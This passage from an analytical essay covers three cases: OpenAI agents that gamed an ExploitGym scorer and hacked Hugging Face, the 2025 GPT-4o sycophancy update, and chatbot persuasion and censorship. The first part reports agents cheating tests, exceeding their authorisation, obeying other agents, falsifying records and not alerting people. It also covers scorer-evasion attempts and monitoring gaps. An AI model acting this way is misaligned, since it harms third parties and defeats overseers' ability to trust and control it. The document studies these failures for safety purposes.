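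OpenAI later let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

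The trouble started in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. It left the note in a service that OpenAI used to supply the agents with software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash didn't know how important the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks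 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings.

On 8 July, the agents set up a new board, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks.

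On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and on 11 July the agents broke in. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

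Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any other intruder for the five days before OpenAI came forward.

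### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues went through about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning each agent wrote before acting, and found that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for them.

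The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason for joining, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. The scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30%.

These counts are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They didn't have time to check its classifications closely, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators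 say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, although its blog post says most of them already had the correct flag. If the agents were after answers, OpenAI could help prevent a repeat by storing the answers more securely. That would have made little difference if they were after the scorer, but telling them how the scorer worked might have stopped them.

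On either account, the agents were pursuing a high score without doing the work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language model's common sense to ease this problem, but knowing what their designer meant evidently wasn't enough to stop these agents from cheating. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

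Some agents were not simply trying to raise their own scores. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts because the results would help the others. Many of them had less to lose, since they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. But because they were willing to sacrifice their own attempts, a penalty for cheating on their own tasks might not have deterred them.

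A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

The agents did keep to some limits. One proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for their consent. Another, apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). One possible explanation for ruling out an email while breaking into a company is that training had given the model a firm rule about deceiving people but a much weaker one about hacking during a hacking test.

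### Changing skill and alignment separately

The table shows what would probably have happened in each incident if the model had been different in one respect.

| Change to the model | Espionage with Claude | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| More skill, same alignment | More break-ins, with less human work | Unclear |
| Same skill, follows its users more closely | More useful to the attackers | No attack |
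| Same skill, won't break into systems without permission | No help, if it sees through the lie | No attack |

More capable agents could have made the Hugging Face incident worse or avoided it. They might have got further into the company's systems. They might also have discovered that the scorer never checked how they got the flag, and simply handed it in and left Hugging Face alone. That would still have been cheating, but it would have harmed only OpenAI's test results.

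Obedience would have prevented the attack only if the agents had obeyed the right people, because some were taking instructions from other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because its user hadn't asked it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Of the 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, a quarter were acting at least partly on an assignment from another agent.

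OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task even when they find exposed credentials. This training would address what went wrong at Hugging Face, but it would also make a model more useful to a group like GTG-1002, because spies need to avoid attention and an agent that crashed a server or attacked some other company would attract it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about misuse therefore already applies to systems much weaker than the ones they had in mind.

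Some alignment training avoids this drawback. OpenAI also plans to teach its models more about the harm that unauthorised access does to other people. A model that had learned this well would have refused to attack Hugging Face whatever the other agents told it. It would also have refused the spies' work if they had described it honestly. But the spies could still have lied, so the provider would still need to check its customers.

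The Hugging Face attack is evidence that alignment work is needed and that OpenAI's fell short. It doesn't show that OpenAI's alignment work reduced the harm, and some related training may have increased it. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes their habit of improvising message boards grew out of that training. This training is closer to capability work than to alignment work, but it changed what the agents tried to do as well as what they could do.

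### The test and the sandbox

OpenAI also gave many of the agents tasks that they couldn't do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, were ones for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. Either that estimate is too high or some models had received credit for impossible tasks by cheating, which OpenAI's scorer would not have caught.

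Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI hadn't given the agents a good way to report that a task was broken and stop. It now plans to reward them for doing so, which would also help it find the broken tasks.

The agents ran without most of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standard instructions and software of a customer product. Such instructions are a low-effort form of alignment work, since they change what a model tries to do. If the result holds up, much of the misconduct depended on what OpenAI had told the agents, even though they knew without being told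 that Hugging Face was off limits. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "could fall" may describe the best result rather than a typical one.

A hundredfold reduction also gives less protection than it seems to when a company runs thousands of agents at once. If each of $n$ agents has an independent chance $p$ of starting something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

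Suppose there are 20,000 agents and each has a probability $p$ of 1 in 1,000 of starting an incident (both figures are invented). At least one will almost certainly do so. If $p$ is a hundred times smaller, the chance is still about 18%. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on the average agent behaving well.

Monitoring might have caught the few that didn't. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That test favours the software, because OpenAI had improved its ability to recognise exactly this kind of behaviour after seeing the incident. But the agents discussed their plans openly and rarely showed any interest in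 hiding from people, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that people could catch bad plans by reading them looks realistic in this case, as long as the monitoring is running.

One could ask how much of the blame belongs to the agents' alignment and how much to the test and the sandbox. Suppose that any one of three changes would have prevented the attack: better aligned agents, a secure sandbox, or a test with no impossible tasks. If each change got full credit for preventing it, the shares would add up to 300%. One way to divide the credit fairly is to imagine making the changes one after another, in every possible order. Whichever change comes first prevents the whole attack, and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit, and the test and the sandbox together account for two-thirds.

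The real share for the test is probably lower than a third, because removing the impossible tasks might not have been enough. Agents had also tried to get around restrictions during training, including on a spreadsheet task, and OpenAI can't ensure that every task in a large training run works properly. A secure sandbox would have protected Hugging Face almost completely, but it would have left OpenAI with agents that would still attack if they could.

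### Whether more capable models behave better

OpenAI's findings show little sign that this kind of misconduct fades as models become more capable and understand instructions better. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents probed systems outside their task more and more often as training went on, while the same training was making the model more skilful. The agents sometimes earned rewards for this probing. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which taught the model to try similar things again.

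OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer. This may be partly because an agent that works for days has more time to come across the board than one that stops after an hour. But developers are building agents to work for longer, so that alone would make the problem more common unless they also change the training.

The published figures don't show whether the research model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take part in the attack. The research model supplied about 95% of the agents in the attack, but OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each model it ran. If 95% of all the agents in the test used the research model, the two models were equally likely to take part. OpenAI says the models were similar in scale, so a difference in how likely they were to take part might suggest that training, rather than size, was responsible.

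The problem doesn't seem to be limited to one company. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents improvising similar message boards. Nobody has published figures showing whether such boards are becoming more common across the industry.

The incident changed what OpenAI built, at least for a while. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI says this came at significant cost and delayed its research. At that point, it gave no results showing whether its new alignment training worked.

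These delays complicate the slower-progress baseline, because looking for misalignment is also alignment work, and here it slowed a leading company down. A fair estimate of how alignment work affects the pace of AI has to subtract pauses like this one from the progress that more useful models bring.

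## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Training on human feedback, the standard way to align a chatbot, helped cause harm in April 2025. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers that users liked. The new version praised users' bad ideas, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. The update had not made GPT-4o's abilities more dangerous, so this harm came from post-training.

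### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to post-training separately and then combines them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on things like correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's behavior.

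The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes looked good individually but together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

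The buttons are likely to favour agreement because people press them just after reading an answer, before they know whether the advice was good. Someone told that his business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up today and lose his savings next year, but the reward signal records only the thumbs-up. OpenAI admitted in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

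OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial measured users' immediate approval, which the model had just been trained to win, so it was a poor way to catch flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its written rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings instead.

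The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason not to release it.

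The update was live for only about four days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At a hypothetical rate of one user in 100,000, it would have given harmful encouragement to 5,000 people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

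### How training comes to favour the wrong answer

Suppose a man tells a chatbot he is sure that antibiotics will cure his cold. The chatbot can correct him, since antibiotics don't work on viruses, or it can agree. In the invented scores below, the main reward signal gives a higher score to the correct answer, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives a higher score to the agreeable one.

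| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs weighted 20% | Total with thumbs weighted 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unwelcome | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreeable but wrong | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The wrong answer scores higher than the correct one once the thumbs signal has about 46% of the weight. Neither signal has changed, and each may look sensible when tested separately.

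Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring answer more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much in an idealised version of the training. If $p$ is the chance that the model agrees with the man, and all agreeing answers get one score and all correct ones another, their result reduces to

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}})}$$

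where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Say the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and $\beta$ is 10. With the thumbs signal at 20% of the weight, training cuts the rate of agreement to under 1%. With the thumbs signal at 60%, the same amount of training raises it to 60%.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed before this training. If it had agreed only once in 1,000 times, the bad reward would have raised that to about 6 in 1,000. In this idealised picture, training on a biased reward amplifies a tendency the model already has, and it adds few wrong answers when the model is nearly certain of the right one.

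Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards are biased this way, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. These weren't the reward models that companies use in their products, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for ChatGPT.

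By the same mathematics, training could reduce this flattery by subtracting a penalty from the model's score whenever it agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.18 would cancel the agreeable answer's advantage, but the model would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before training. Lowering that rate further would take a larger penalty. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and a model trained to score well may learn kinds of flattery that the detector misses.

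### Whether human feedback created the tendency

Casper and colleagues left open how much RLHF adds to the flattery that models show without it. Two studies, from 2022 and 2023, pointed to different causes.

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first described themselves and their views. Larger models were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's view, with or without RLHF. This suggests the tendency comes from learning to predict text. People's opinions on one subject help predict what they and their friends will say next, so a base model that gives a matching answer may be making a good prediction rather than trying to please anyone.

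But the result didn't hold for every company's models. A forum post titled *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports running one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models. Two of them, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user 56.7% and 52.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree. Some models that OpenAI had trained further were clearly sycophantic. Learning to predict text therefore doesn't inevitably make a model agree as readily as the other base models did.

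Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of flattery in human ratings. They found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all flattered users. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. They then had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data using 23 features, and tested which features predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

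Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were much more persuasive than ordinary flattery.

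Perez's and Sharma's findings conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which they attribute partly to its earlier training. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy, such as praising work that the user liked. So RLHF probably strengthened a tendency that Claude 2 already had. It also didn't remove that tendency, which a reward model that strongly favoured the truth should have done.

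### Newer models and newer data

These studies used models that are now several generations old. The newest work on the cause, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. A model that agrees with a correct claim is being accurate, and counting that agreement as flattery exaggerates the problem.

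They analysed three sets of human ratings, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used. For each set, they measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing models), and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with claims that deserved it. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from people who like being flattered.

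One exception was when users made unjustified claims about morality or their relationships. The gap there was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are users rating answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's paid raters imagined that they had written the requests. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that feedback is most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The three datasets differ in too many ways to prove this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the people who asked the questions.

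Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, and used these to train a small Llama model. Criteria that emphasised a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. They had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result shows a possible failure rather than a typical one.

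The largest effect in the Meta experiment came after training. The researchers gave 14 models a description of the user just before the user's message, as a chatbot with a memory might, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The experiment provides some evidence of one, although its users were synthetic and each model answered only a single message. It also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies, the increased personalisation promised in the company's first post. Letting people choose a blunter chatbot could help, but telling the chatbot more about them may make sycophancy worse.

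Sycophancy was still widespread after OpenAI withdrew the update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it sounds, because the sample contained only people judged to be in the wrong, and a model choosing sides at random would have sided with them about as often.

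### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, as the person Reddit users had blamed. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

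| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

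Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

The experiments clearly show that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a quarrel, but it is less clear how much of the change comes from flattery, because the flattering chatbot was compared with one that found fault. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), used two versions of GPT-4o in the live chat. One was told to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." If a balanced adviser, who would do neither, had an effect halfway between the two, flattery would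 account for only about 0.25 of the 0.49-point difference in the live chat. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

It's also unclear whether being less willing to apologise was always bad. Outside readers had decided who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had done so for the real ones, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

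The evidence of dependence is weaker still. Participants who received flattery rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A stated intention after one session doesn't establish that people came to rely on the chatbot or saw less of their friends. The results do show that companies have a commercial reason to tolerate flattery, and that users will keep rewarding it with higher ratings.

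### People in crisis

The most serious allegations concern delusions and suicide. In June 2025 the New York Times published an article by Kashmir Hill about people who had spiralled after conversations with a chatbot. The article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanation, cites similar cases in Rolling Stone. It argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the April update made this much worse. It leaves open how often this happens, which anecdotes can't show.

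Cheng and colleagues cite several reports that link flattering chatbots to self-harm and suicide, including a CNN report from August 2025 on a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. A claim that ChatGPT contributed to a death remains an allegation unless a court upholds it. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, so any link to a death months earlier or later would have to involve another version of the model and more general faults than those OpenAI admitted to in its two posts.

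Transcripts can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, which is serious whatever happened next, but it is much harder to show that the chatbot changed the outcome. If, say, 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, then about 50,000 of 500 million users would do so even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them might have talked to it beforehand. Counting the users who show signs of crisis wouldn't reveal the chatbot's effect either, because people already in distress look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot that responds well may save some of them.

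A better test would compare what happens to similar people who use more and less sycophantic versions of the same model. OpenAI could have run a similar test in April 2025, because it gave the new version to a small group of users first. But it looked at ratings and usage, which may both rise when the chatbot confirms a user's delusion.

### Flattery against three baselines

Whether alignment work caused this harm depends on what one compares the flattering assistant with. The figures below are invented and assume each user tells the model one mistaken belief a week.

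| | Weekly users | Share of mistaken beliefs it endorses | Endorsed each week | Corrected each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 1 million | 50% | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Flattering assistant | 500 million | 40% | 200 million | 300 million |
| Better-trained assistant | 500 million | 15% | 75 million | 425 million |

Without post-training, there would be no mass-market companion to flatter users, because few people would confide in a program that might continue their message instead of answering it. In the table, the assistant is less sycophantic than the base model in any one conversation, yet it endorses 400 times as many mistaken beliefs because so many more people use it. On this comparison, alignment work created nearly all of the harm and nearly all of the 300 million corrections, so anyone who blames it for the harm should also credit it with the corrections.

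If the updated GPT-4o is compared with a better-trained assistant, its flattery is a training defect that more alignment work can reduce. This comparison is more useful for a company that has already decided to offer a chatbot, and OpenAI's rollback provides a real example. The rollback returned users to a version with similar abilities and more balanced answers, so the extra harm from the update came from the difference in how the two versions were trained. The repair was also alignment work, as are the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added afterwards.

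The third comparison is with a world in which OpenAI had never offered a flattering model but its competitors had. All the major developers in Cheng's tests had sycophantic models, so many of ChatGPT's users would have found flattery elsewhere. Competition seems to have limited only the most blatant flattery. People complained about the April update within days, which gave OpenAI a business reason to withdraw it, but participants in the experiments preferred the milder flattery of an ordinary chatbot and wanted more of it. Customers are unlikely to demand that companies remove flattery they enjoy, so removing it depends on developers willing to accept lower ratings or regulators who require it.

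## Political persuasion and censorship by chatbots

OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to flatter its users, but a developer can deliberately use the same training methods to change people's political opinions or keep information from them. Researchers have run large experiments on persuasion that separate the effect of training from that of model size. The evidence on censorship is less direct and comes mostly from comparing what different models refuse to discuss.

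### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the common assumption that chatbots will become more persuasive simply by getting larger. Their study covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They told each model to argue for a particular position, and participants talked with it for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the gap between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

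| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing to train the base model | 1.59 |
| A reward model for persuasion, used with open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same method, used with companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| A prompt to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

The first row describes a trend across models. If the computing grows by a factor of $k$, the predicted gain is

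$$1.59 \times \log_{10} k$$

so a hundredfold increase adds about 3.2 points. The trend was slightly steeper among open-weight models that had all received identical chat training, so differences in post-training don't explain it.

The reward model is like the one in RLHF, except that it learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method added 2.32 points, the same gain that the trend predicts from about 29 times as much computing. It raised a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without encountering a large company's safeguards.

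Prompting increased persuasion nearly as much. Models instructed in a few sentences to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The biggest difference in persuasiveness came from OpenAI's ordinary product training, which may not have been aimed at persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were the same size and differed only in post-training. Getting the same gain from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computing.

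Scale still matters more than these comparisons suggest. The models in the study spanned more than four orders of magnitude in computing, which on the same trend corresponds to a gain of over 6 points, more than any single change in training produced. So capability progress probably accounts for much of chatbots' current persuasive power, and post-training is likely to account for more of the next increase. Every model in the study had at least basic chat training, so the results compare different kinds of post-training and can't show how persuasive a base model would be.

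More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model for persuasion lowered accuracy in open-weight models by about another 2 points.

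False claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that make many claims seem to get more of them wrong. But when the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Training open-weight models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness almost unchanged. This suggests that developers could train models for accuracy without making them much less persuasive. That would reduce one part of the harm, but campaigns could still use the models to change votes.

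### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared six commercial models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, yet the models moved opinions 4.6 points further.

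The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters still trailed the AI by about 4 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, which also reduced its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

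Some of this advantage was artificial, because the debaters couldn't paste in text they had prepared. But most of it seems to come from fast writing and broad knowledge, which are capabilities. Alignment work contributed by making the models argue for the position they were given. None of them needed special training in persuasion.

The models could also change people's behaviour. In another experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. This use of persuasion could do good, and a safeguard that stopped models from persuading anyone would prevent it.

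However, the effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid to talk about politics, for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. The danger may therefore depend more on how often people talk to a chatbot than on the effect of a single conversation, but these experiments did not test repeated conversations.

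Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies building these models could give one side an advantage in a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government could make that decision for the companies.

### Where a censor can intervene

Ball and Hackemann, in *Position*, describe three stages at which a company or government can suppress or slant a model's answers.

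| Stage | Who can use it | Computing cost | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Whoever trains the base model | Very high | Fundamental, because the model never learns the material |
| Post-training | Anyone with the model's parameters | Moderate to high | Persistent, but further training can undo it |
| Controls while the model runs, such as hidden instructions and filters | Whoever runs the model | Negligible to moderate | Superficial |

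Chinese companies have censored chatbots in three ways. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, companies remove text containing forbidden keywords before training and then train models to refuse political questions. *Financial Times* journalists also watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write a critical answer about Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter blocked the answer.

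Grok is the best-known example of political steering by an owner. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted. Ball and Hackemann trace the shift to Grok's system prompt, which xAI can rewrite in minutes without retraining the model. They also say that xAI realigned the model to promote Musk's views, including claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *State media control influences large language models* that xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's software steered it towards a particular political topic. This acknowledgement does not confirm that Musk ordered the change.

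The method was easy but imprecise. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler. An owner with better alignment methods could have changed the answers he disliked without this side effect, and the change would have been harder to notice.

Ball and Hackemann count all three stages as alignment. Only post-training and system prompts qualify if the test is whether a measure changes what the model tries to do. Filters on data and outputs are older, simpler tools that a censor would have had without alignment work.

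### Chinese rules and refusal rates

Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 generative AI services and 306 apps with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

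Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the regulator makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The written minimum seems to be much lower. SAMR and SAC's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. According to a summary by the firm Tech Jack Solutions, it requires at least 500 questions for the model to refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of a sample of them. It also requires at least 500 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those. If the summary is right, the Chinese government wants chatbots that refuse certain questions but remain useful for everything else.

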